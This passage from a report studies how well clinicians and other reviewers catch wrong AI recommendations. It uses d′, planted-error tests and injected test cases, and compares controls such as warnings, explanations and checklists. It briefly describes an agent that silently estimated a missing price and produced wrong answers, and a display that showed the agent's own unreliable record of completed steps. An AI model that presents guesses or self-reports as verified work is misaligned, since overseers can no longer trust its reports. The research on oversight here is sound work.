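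In these terms, the catch rate is the hit rate, and the false rejection rate is the false alarm rate. In the simplest model, every letter gives the clinician some degree of doubt about its label. The doubt varies from letter to letter along a bell curve, and the curve for wrong labels lies further up the scale than the curve for right ones. The clinician rejects a label when the doubt passes a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

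d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(10%) is about −1.28. In the previous section's example, clinicians caught 60% of wrong labels and rejected 10% of right ones, which gives d′ = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. If they rejected right and wrong labels equally often, d′ would be zero.

Clinicians with the same d′ can have very different catch rates if their thresholds differ. The table applies a d′ of 1.53 to the hospital's 40 wrong and 960 right labels per week.

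| How readily clinicians reject | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Wrong labels missed | Right labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 30% | 2% | 28 | 19 |
| As in the earlier example | 60% | 10% | 16 | 96 |
| Often | 84% | 30% | 6 | 288 |
| Often enough to catch 95% | 95% | 54% | 2 | 522 |

Telling clinicians to be more careful may only lower their threshold for rejecting a label, so that they catch more wrong labels but also reject more correct ones. At this d′, they can meet the hospital's 95% target only by rejecting more than half of the correct labels. To catch 95% of wrong labels while rejecting no more than 10% of correct ones, they would need a d′ of about 2.9. That would require making wrong labels easier to recognise, for example by giving clinicians more of the letter or more time to read it.

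The formula assumes that both curves are bell-shaped with the same spread, which may not be true of real doubt. It also can't give a finite value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so researchers commonly add half a case to each count and one case to each total before calculating the rates. For a hospital, d′ is most useful alongside the two rates, since patients experience the misses and the false rejections.

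### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the clinicians catch all 29 errors in a test. If their true catch rate were only 90%, the chance of this would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Since this is below 5%, the hospital can claim a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. To claim a catch rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, it needs 59 catches in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. In general, the number required is the smallest *n* for which the claimed rate raised to the power *n* is no more than 0.05.

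With one miss, the number of planted errors the hospital would need rises to 46 to support a claim of 90%, and to 93 to support 95%. The hospital has to choose the number of planted errors and permitted misses before testing, because a team that keeps testing until it sees 29 catches in a row will eventually see them by luck. A pass mark of 95 catches in 100 supports a claim of only about 90%.

The rule can also fail good reviewers. Clinicians who catch 95% of errors have only a 23% chance of catching all 29 planted errors. A failed test therefore means that the hospital has not yet shown that its clinicians catch at least 90% of errors, not that they catch fewer.

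All these figures assume that the cases are independent. If the hospital writes 59 versions of the same letter about osteoarthritis and swollen joints, a clinician who spots the pattern once will probably spot it every time, and the hospital will have tested only one kind of error. Judgements by the same person are also correlated, because some people are more careful than others.

A realistic test is still practical. At an error rate of 4%, a set with 59 wrong labels contains 1,475 letters, which eight clinicians spending 20 seconds per letter would finish in just over an hour. Each would see about seven wrong labels, too few to assess individual clinicians but enough to assess the arrangement. If judgements by the same clinician had a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction would divide the 59 by about 1.6, leaving the equivalent of 36 independent cases. Catching all 59 would then support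 a claimed catch rate of roughly 92% instead of 95%. The hospital would need another 59 wrong labels for each additional type of error it wants to make the same claim about.

### Expertise and difficulty

The best-known experiment of this kind, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. Sánchez (2026) reviews it in detail in *Augmentation or erosion?*. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks, and then assigned a category themselves. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

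| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With good advice, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that monitored only those cases would not have known how much accuracy could depend on experience. With wrong advice, even the very experienced group gave the wrong category more than half the time. However, the study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect the loss of helpful advice on difficult images.

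Rainey and colleagues did record people's judgements before showing them the AI's advice. They asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. Each person was given three examinations from a set of 21. They first judged the images alone, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the model, and finally saw the model's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The model was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations, once with 99.3% confidence.

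| Accuracy | Before AI | After heatmap | After AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |

When the advice was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and the radiographers' by 4.3. These falls can't be compared with the much larger ones in the mammogram experiment, because they are measured from participants' answers before any advice. They are also uncertain. The radiographers made only 39 final decisions with wrong advice, so 4.3 points is about two decisions. The researchers reported statistically significant changes for cases where the AI was right and for examinations that showed an abnormality, but not for cases where the AI was wrong. Most participants used a home computer or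 a phone, which makes small fractures harder to see and may explain their low initial accuracy.

When a question is so hard that people have to guess, they have little reason to trust their own answer over a wrong recommendation. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and report that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often.

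In the experiment with the lowest rate of following wrong advice, participants could check the answer for themselves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, about half of it wrong, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in an estimated 8.3% of trials with wrong advice, compared with 18.2% for the public.

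Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have made the cadets more discerning, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, who would have scored 50% by guessing. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice after the researchers controlled for the other differences, so skill alone is not an adequate explanation. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

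Training did not protect a group of physicians in Pakistan from wrong AI recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. They could consult AI recommendations but did not have to use them. Half were offered the unaltered recommendations of ChatGPT-4o, a model that newer ones have since replaced. The other half were offered recommendations into which the researchers had put deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

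Across all six cases, blinded graders gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the unaltered advice had the same effect in both groups, the whole difference came from the three cases with altered advice, where the average loss was about 28 points. As Sánchez notes, every physician had taken the course, so the trial shows that the training did not prevent the harm, but it cannot show whether the training reduced it.

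### Misleading advice and missing advice

Most of these experiments test errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure errors of omission, such as missing the swollen joints that the tool's summary left out.

Sánchez describes a small experiment that did examine them. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers had the same images in both conditions, so the prompts had not hidden anything. Even without AI, the median reader missed nearly three in ten of these cancers, so a team that measured only the assisted readers might have blamed the AI for all the misses.

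The direction and size of an error also affect how often people catch it. Dong and colleagues' experts caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. On a five-point scale, they caught 29% of scores that differed from the original by two points, 41% of those that differed by three, and 55% of those that differed by four, where the system had replaced the best possible score with the worst or the reverse. "Urgent" and "routine" are also two steps apart on Roberts's scale, but steps on a teaching scale and a medical one are not equivalent, so the hospital cannot use 29% as its estimate of how often such an error would be caught.

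The source of the advice seems to matter less. In another experiment that Sánchez summarises, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Kahn's participants also switched answers about as often for an analyst as for an algorithm. A hospital would probably not assume that a junior colleague's notes were right 96% of the time, but if it replaced its tool with those notes, it might have much the same problem.

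### What counts as a catch

Dong and colleagues asked the experts to rate their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5, and counted a rating of 1 or 2 as doubt. The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly doubted 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of −0.15 + 1.28, or about 1.1. A 3 on a planted error counted as a miss. Both rates would have been higher if the researchers had counted a 3 as doubt.

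They emphasise instead that a planted error received lower agreement than a correct score 77% of the time. Under the bell-curve model this corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, so the two results describe the same ability. The 77% is not a catch rate, since the process in this experiment let through more than half of the errors.

The experts also seldom changed their own ratings. They revised 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score, so noticing a problem made little difference to whether they revised. This is less alarming because they had already rated each video before seeing the AI's score, so an expert who disagreed with the AI was right to keep a sound rating.

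In the hospital, the tool's label takes effect unless the clinician changes it, so a clinician who doubts a wrong "routine" label but confirms it has not caught the error. If clinicians doubted 44% of wrong labels but changed only half of those, the catch rate would be 22%. The hospital should measure catches by the final label, and record doubt separately if it wants to know why errors go uncorrected. A high rate of doubt with few corrections suggests that something discourages clinicians from changing labels, such as the report they have to file after each change.

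Kahn and colleagues counted only switches from a participant's first answer to the wrong answer that the AI recommended. Participants had only two answers to choose from, so if their first answer was wrong, wrong advice matched it. They then had no reason to switch, and the error remained without counting as automation bias. The cadets' 8.3% therefore does not imply that they caught the other 91.7%.

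The choice of denominator can also halve a rate. The paper first gives the share of wrong switches as 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, but these percentages include trials with correct advice, where that error was impossible. The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% count only trials with wrong advice.

A related problem affects the paper's figure for "algorithm aversion", the failure to follow correct advice, which was about 45% in both groups. The totals used to calculate it are close to the number of easy trials with AI advice in the whole experiment. The 45% therefore seems to include many people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The 45% should not be read as a false rejection rate.

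The physicians' trial reports a score, not a catch rate. According to MedPath, which reproduces the trial's registration, a physician's leading diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the most accurate one, 9 if it was a reasonable alternative and none if it was wrong. Physicians scored 90.5% when the advice was unaltered and 76.1% when it contained errors. A physician who rejected the wrong advice but chose a reasonable alternative would have caught the error and still lost half the points.

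The published figures for three of the experiments allow a rough calculation of both rates. Rainey's participants had only two possible answers, so a correct answer with wrong advice was a catch and a wrong answer with correct advice was a false rejection. In the mammogram experiment, a radiologist could reject a wrong category and choose another wrong one, so the catch rates and d′ are minimums.

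| Reviewers | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | At least 20% | 20% | At least 0.0 |
| Very experienced radiologists | At least 46% | 18% | At least 0.8 |
| Student radiographers | 49% | 43% | 0.2 |
| Qualified radiographers | 64% | 35% | 0.8 |
| Experts rating teaching videos | 44% | 10% | 1.1 |

The qualified radiographers have the highest catch rate in the table, but they rejected more than a third of the correct diagnoses. The video experts caught fewer errors but were better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones. When a question has two possible answers, someone tossing a coin will catch half of all errors, so the students' 49% is not evidence that they were checking anything. None of these groups comes near the d′ of 2.9 that the hospital's clinicians would need to catch 95% of wrong labels while rejecting 10% of correct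 ones.

### What the experiments leave out

The advice in these experiments was often simulated. The radiologists in the mammogram study saw suggestions that no working product had made, and Dong and Qazi altered the output of real systems. People may respond differently to a tool they have used every day for a year. Ten correct suggestions at the start of a session are a poor substitute for months of correct labels. If long experience of a reliable tool makes people less watchful, a short experiment will overestimate how many errors they catch in practice.

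The high error rates probably have the same effect. Rainey's participants rated their trust in the AI at about 4 out of 5 at the start and 3.3 after only three examinations. A clinician who has just seen the tool fail several times has a good reason to read the next letter closely. The hospital's clinicians see 24 correct labels for every wrong one and may see hundreds before they notice a mistake.

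Participants also knew that researchers were studying their answers, which tends to make people careful. On the other hand, mistakes in an experiment harm no patients, so a radiologist may check a research image less carefully than a mammogram in the clinic. The cadets also had little to gain, since their reward was a bonus of 0.1% of their course marks. The lack of consequences could make the measured catch rates too low, and nobody has shown which of these effects is larger. Sánchez concludes that the mammogram experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

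The hospital can still learn a good deal about its own design from a planted-error test. If clinicians in a quiet room, with a researcher watching, miss most of the letters with an incomplete summary, the hospital has no basis for counting the confirmation step as protection against that error. It can replace the summary and repeat the test with new letters of the same kind, without exposing any patient to a wrong label. A good result needs more caution because it may depend on clinicians knowing they are being tested. The hospital would have to confirm it by mixing test cases into their ordinary work.

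## Experiments on which controls help reviewers

If the planted-error test shows that clinicians miss half of the wrong labels, the hospital has to change its design. The usual suggestions are a warning that the tool makes mistakes, an explanation or confidence score beside each label, a rule that clinicians record their own judgement first, and a better screen. Researchers have tested all of these on people reviewing AI advice, and several made little difference to how many errors they caught.

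It helps to ask whether a control gives the reviewer evidence that does not come from the AI. For the woman with swollen joints, that evidence is in the third paragraph of the GP's letter. Getting the clinician to read that paragraph could change her decision. Listing the tool's reasons for "routine" gives her more of the tool's argument, which she is supposed to be checking.

Overall accuracy rises when people accept more correct advice, even if they miss as many errors as before. This section therefore reports results for wrong and correct advice separately wherever the published figures allow.

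### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

A warning is the easiest control to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with students and online participants, who played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each tissue sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and participants only had to decide which colour was more common. The AI's label, shown above the picture, was wrong for 10 of 60 samples, all with the same 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

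The table shows how often participants correctly classified the type of sample that the AI got wrong. With the AI on, this frequency is their catch rate.

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | AI on | AI off afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 71% | 81% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 80% | 87% |
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 87% | 93% |
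| 2 (198 people) | No warning | About 70% | About 72% |
| 2 | General warning about errors and bias | About 83% | About 86% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 65% | 76% |
| 3 | General warning about errors and bias | 68% | 85% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 96% | 94% |

The first two experiments favour warnings, with some qualifications. In the first, students who read about the 20% error rate did significantly better than those who read nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. They did not differ significantly from students who read the same figure expressed as 80% accuracy, so the experiment is weak evidence that the wording matters. In the second, the unwarned group read only that AI "can help to reduce human error", so the experiment partly compared a warning with an endorsement of AI.

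The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that never used the AI. This time, the warning raised the catch rate by only three percentage points while the AI was on, which was not significant. The gap was wider after the AI was turned off. Vicente and Matute credit the warning with reducing the errors that continued after that point, because the unwarned group still did significantly worse than the group that never used the AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the lasting benefit is uncertain too.

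Warnings did not make people reject good advice. Participants in all three experiments made few mistakes when the AI was right, whatever they had read.

People often already knew that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, the students who read nothing about accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate, but they still caught the fewest errors. A reviewer who has been warned that some labels are wrong still doesn't know which ones. The evidence in this task was directly below the label, and people without AI classified 96% of the same samples correctly, yet a wrong label still misled people who used the AI about a third of the time. The hospital should not assume that putting the full letter beside the label will be enough for reviewers to catch wrong labels.

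The errors that persisted also matter for the planted-error test. If the hospital compares its clinicians with colleagues who sort the letters unaided, those colleagues should never have used the tool, because people who have used it may repeat its errors even without it.

Warnings may also lose their effect as people get used to them. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), AI disclaimers did not substantially reduce people's trust or their belief that the information was correct. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and familiar users seemed to treat it as background text. The study measured people's ratings, not whether they caught errors, but a clinician who sees the same banner on 180 letters would probably stop reading it.

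### Explaining the recommendation

The evidence on explanations has been mixed for years, although they seem more promising because they deal with the particular case. Vicente and Matute cite studies in both directions, including one from 2023 by Jabbour and colleagues on explanations of biased models. They also cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. A more recent review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a map of the image areas behind the prediction raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

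Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from scans and a short description. One group worked without AI, and the others received answers from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4.

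| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists followed correct diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

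Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes. The last column does not support this, since radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as without it. They followed more of the correct diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and the AI was also right more often when it gave its reasoning.

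Two further analyses gave different results on how much of the gain came from the format. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the AI's correctness, but it had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Only four of the 20 diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning were wrong, so one unusual case could have changed the catch rate considerably.

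Radiologists followed the first suggestion in the list of five in most cases where that suggestion was wrong, even though the list offered alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list seems complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. That explains only part of the result, because in three of the seven cases with a wrong first suggestion, the right diagnosis was further down the list. The formats also failed on different cases, and some radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own.

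The effort needed to check an explanation is a better guide to whether it helps. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the problem. It also summarises a study in which showing people part of a solution protected them better than giving no explanation, and showing the complete solution protected them better still.

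This suggests that explanations will help the hospital less with missed urgent cases, which do the most harm, than with routine cases wrongly marked urgent. A clinician can check "urgent because both hands have been swollen for six weeks" by looking at the quoted sentence. But to check "routine because nothing suggests inflammation", she has to read the whole letter, which is the work the explanation was meant to save.

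### Showing how confident the AI is

A clinician can use a confidence score to decide where to spend her time, but the score adds no information about the patient. It is useful only if the tool's mistakes tend to get low scores. The woman's letter might well get a high score, because a long history of osteoarthritis usually does mean "routine".

The radiographers in Rainey's study saw the model's confidence score together with its diagnosis, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the score. Agarwal and colleagues found that reviewers put in less effort when a prediction was confident, which saves time when the recommendation is correct but means that confident mistakes get less scrutiny.

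A test has to vary confidence and correctness separately to measure both effects. The experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does this by showing participants a verdict on a factual claim. The verdict is right or wrong and has high or low certainty, and participants choose whether to use it or do more research. The hospital could do the same with its planted errors. Before that, it can easily check whether a score is worth displaying by looking up the scores the tool gave to letters it is known to have mislabelled. If most of those scores were high, displaying them would make clinicians less likely to catch the errors.

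### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

A clinician who must choose a label before seeing the tool's label has to look for evidence herself. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this requirement along with other "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice significantly more than explanations did, but people tended to perform better with the designs they liked and trusted less. People with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy thinking hard, benefited most.

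Later results have been less encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing measures failed to reduce bias when 373 participants used AI recommendations to judge the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy hard thinking less, which fits the pattern from 2021. Hospitals cannot select clinicians for this trait, and clinicians with a backlog have little time to think hard about each case.

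Judging first did not help doctors notice that an AI was getting worse, either. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with a system whose reliability declined over four blocks of cases. Half saw the recommendation immediately, and half made their own diagnosis first. Only three in each group mentioned the decline without prompting. When asked directly about changes in the system, ten who saw the recommendation immediately and eight who judged first said they had noticed the decline. Those who judged first could have noticed that they were disagreeing with the system more often, but they would have had to keep count. Software could keep count for them, and a sudden rise in disagreement would give the hospital a reason to inspect the tool.

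Forming a judgement before seeing advice can protect people who hold on to that judgement from some wrong advice, but it can also reduce the benefit they get from correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians received them before forming a first impression, but hardly helped afterwards.

The main drawback is the time required. If clinicians have to read and label every letter themselves, the tool no longer saves any reading, although it may still catch some of their mistakes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes design workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The hospital could limit the requirement to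 letters that its separate rule picks out for new swelling or lost function. It would also have to show clinicians the full letter at that point instead of the two-line summary.

### Asking the AI to argue both sides

Making a judgement before consulting the model offers little protection to someone who does not know the subject. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions about medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants recorded a probability for each before talking to a language model. These first answers were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and its initial answer was correct for three of each person's four questions.

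Each participant therefore faced one wrong answer, and 72 of the 192 ended with the right answer, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they rejected about 18% of the correct answers. The model alone scored 75%, so on average people made its answers slightly worse. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together what they had learned from several questions.

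Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. But these participants did significantly better when the model's initial answer was wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss when it was right. If the two groups did equally well when the model was right, the four-point difference overall implies a difference of roughly 16 points when it was wrong.

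This result was exploratory, and someone needs to replicate it before a hospital relies on it. These participants' probability estimates were also less well calibrated, meaning that they matched the actual outcomes less closely. Still, the effect has a plausible cause. To argue for "urgent", the referral tool would have to search the letter for supporting evidence, and it might then quote the swollen joints that its summary left out. The argument comes from the same AI, but it directs the clinician to evidence against the original label. Overall accuracy would barely reflect this benefit, because only 4% of the hospital's labels are wrong. A 16-point rise in the catch rate would increase the share of correct final labels by only 0.6 points.

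Recchia and colleagues also tested whether an AI could help people investigate its own answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check the answer.

The list did not help. Participants with it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. The list reduced how far participants moved towards GPT-4's answer when that answer was right, but not when it was wrong. Specialists judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

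In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their own research. They had access to independent evidence, but they already knew which answer they were checking and may have given more weight to evidence that agreed with it. For the second group of recruits, the researchers added a bonus of $15 per correct answer. This made no visible difference, although they changed other instructions at the same time. Ten people who did the research without any AI answer also scored 73%.

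A clinician who opens the letter to confirm "routine" is in a similar position. She may stop after the first two paragraphs, which are about osteoarthritis. If she had to answer a fixed question that the tool did not write, such as "What has changed in the last three months?", she would need to read the third paragraph whichever label she expected to confirm. None of these experiments tested such a question, so the hospital would need to test it with planted errors.

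### Redesigning the display of an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching several websites, and its reviewer may have to check the record of every step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first experiment, participants used an agent that listed its actions alongside screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none got the right total.

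The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linking to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements followed by the agent's assumptions. They accepted 92%, 83% and 100% of the correct answers, respectively. The checklist took longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart showed that process most clearly, and participants recognised the fewest wrong answers with it.

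For the final study, the researchers added the checklist and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to the relevant step. Twelve new participants reviewed four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
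| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, entirely because participants rejected two fewer correct answers. They caught errors faster but did not catch more of them, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement, and the confidence estimate is also imprecise.

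The false confidence may have arisen because the researchers marked each requirement according to the agent's own record. If the agent had wrongly recorded a step as complete, the display showed a green tick. The new display made the agent's account easier to read but no more reliable. Participants could also browse the web with either display, and many repeated the task themselves. This independent evidence may have made the difference in results between the displays smaller than it would be in a hurried office.

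Participants especially liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and asked for more information about what it had searched for and not found. The referral screen could offer something similar by listing every sentence of the letter with no counterpart in the summary. Ordinary text-matching software could produce a rough list without relying on the tool's selection of what to include.

### Effects and costs compared

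| Control | Effect on catch rate | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Rose from about 70% to 83% in one experiment, and from 65% to 68% (not significant) in the next | Almost none, though people may stop noticing it | Moderate: large experiments, but an easy task and no clinicians |
| Stating the error rate | Rose from 71% to 87% | Almost none, if the hospital knows the rate | Weak to moderate: one experiment with students |
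| Step-by-step explanation | No clear change: 70%, compared with 69–75% for little or no explanation | About three times as much text to read | Weak for wrong cases: 101 radiologists, but only four wrong diagnoses |
| List of five diagnoses | Lower: 20–37% | About three times as much text to read | Weak: the AI made different errors in each format |
| Confidence score | Unknown | Less attention to confident mistakes | Very weak: the radiographers' experiment did not isolate it |
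| Judging before seeing the advice | Higher in 2021, no improvement in later psychiatric decisions | Most of the time the AI would have saved, and people like it less | Mixed |
| Arguments for both answers | Higher, perhaps by about 16 points | More to read, and less well calibrated probabilities | Weak: an exploratory result |
| AI-written research questions | No significant change | Less confidence in correct answers | Moderate: 106 people with 48 questions each |
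| Checklist linked to an agent's record | No change: 13 of 24 with either display | More confidence in missed errors | Weak: 12 people |

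## Injected test cases in working systems

Participants in the planted-error experiments knew that researchers were studying them. To find out what clinicians catch on an ordinary day, the hospital can mix *injected test cases*, which are artificial letters with a known right answer, into their real work. Airports have tested security screeners in a similar way for about two decades, and data from one airport show how many test cases are needed for a fair score.

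### Fictional weapons in real bags

An airport screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag, often for only about six seconds, and then clears or rejects the bag (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). Staff usually search a rejected bag by hand. Real bombs and guns are so rare that an airport cannot judge its screeners by how many they find.

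Many airports therefore use *threat image projection* (TIP), software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the software inserted it. If it did, the screener examines the bag's image again without the weapon; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. Screeners in the European Union whose hit rate falls below a threshold must have extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

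Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 test events from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The software inserted fictional items into 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that it was measuring their performance.

### How many tests a fair score needs

Two equally skilled screeners can get different scores because one happened to receive harder images. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. Buser and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 0.7 for comparing groups or getting a first indication. If a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, the recommendation is at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9.

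To estimate reliability, the researchers split each screener's results into two random halves, measured how closely the halves agreed across all screeners, and repeated this 10,000 times. Reliability rose with the number of events as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, and r₂ is the reliability of a test *k* times as long. About 100 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the average hit rate stayed below 0.9. To find out how many events a higher reliability requires, we can solve the formula for *k*:

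k = r₂ × (1 − r₁) ÷ (r₁ × (1 − r₂))

For a reliability of 0.8, k = (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2) = 1.71, or about 171 events. For 0.9, k = (0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1) = 3.86, or about 386 events. The table shows how much work this would mean for the hospital, assuming eight clinicians share its 1,000 letters a week equally and 2.9% of the letters are tests.

| Reliability | Test cases per person | Cases each person must handle | Time for one clinician |
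|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | About 3,450 | 28 weeks |
| 0.8 | 171 | About 5,900 | 47 weeks |
| 0.9 | 386 | About 13,300 | 2 years |

These figures are somewhat optimistic. Averaged over all eight half-years, the airport needed 125, 214 and 481 events for the three levels of reliability. The number needed for a reliability of 0.7 roughly doubled, from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, because the average hit rate rose and the screeners' scores bunched together near the top. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 events, more than any screener had. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, and the data are not enough to tell which. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

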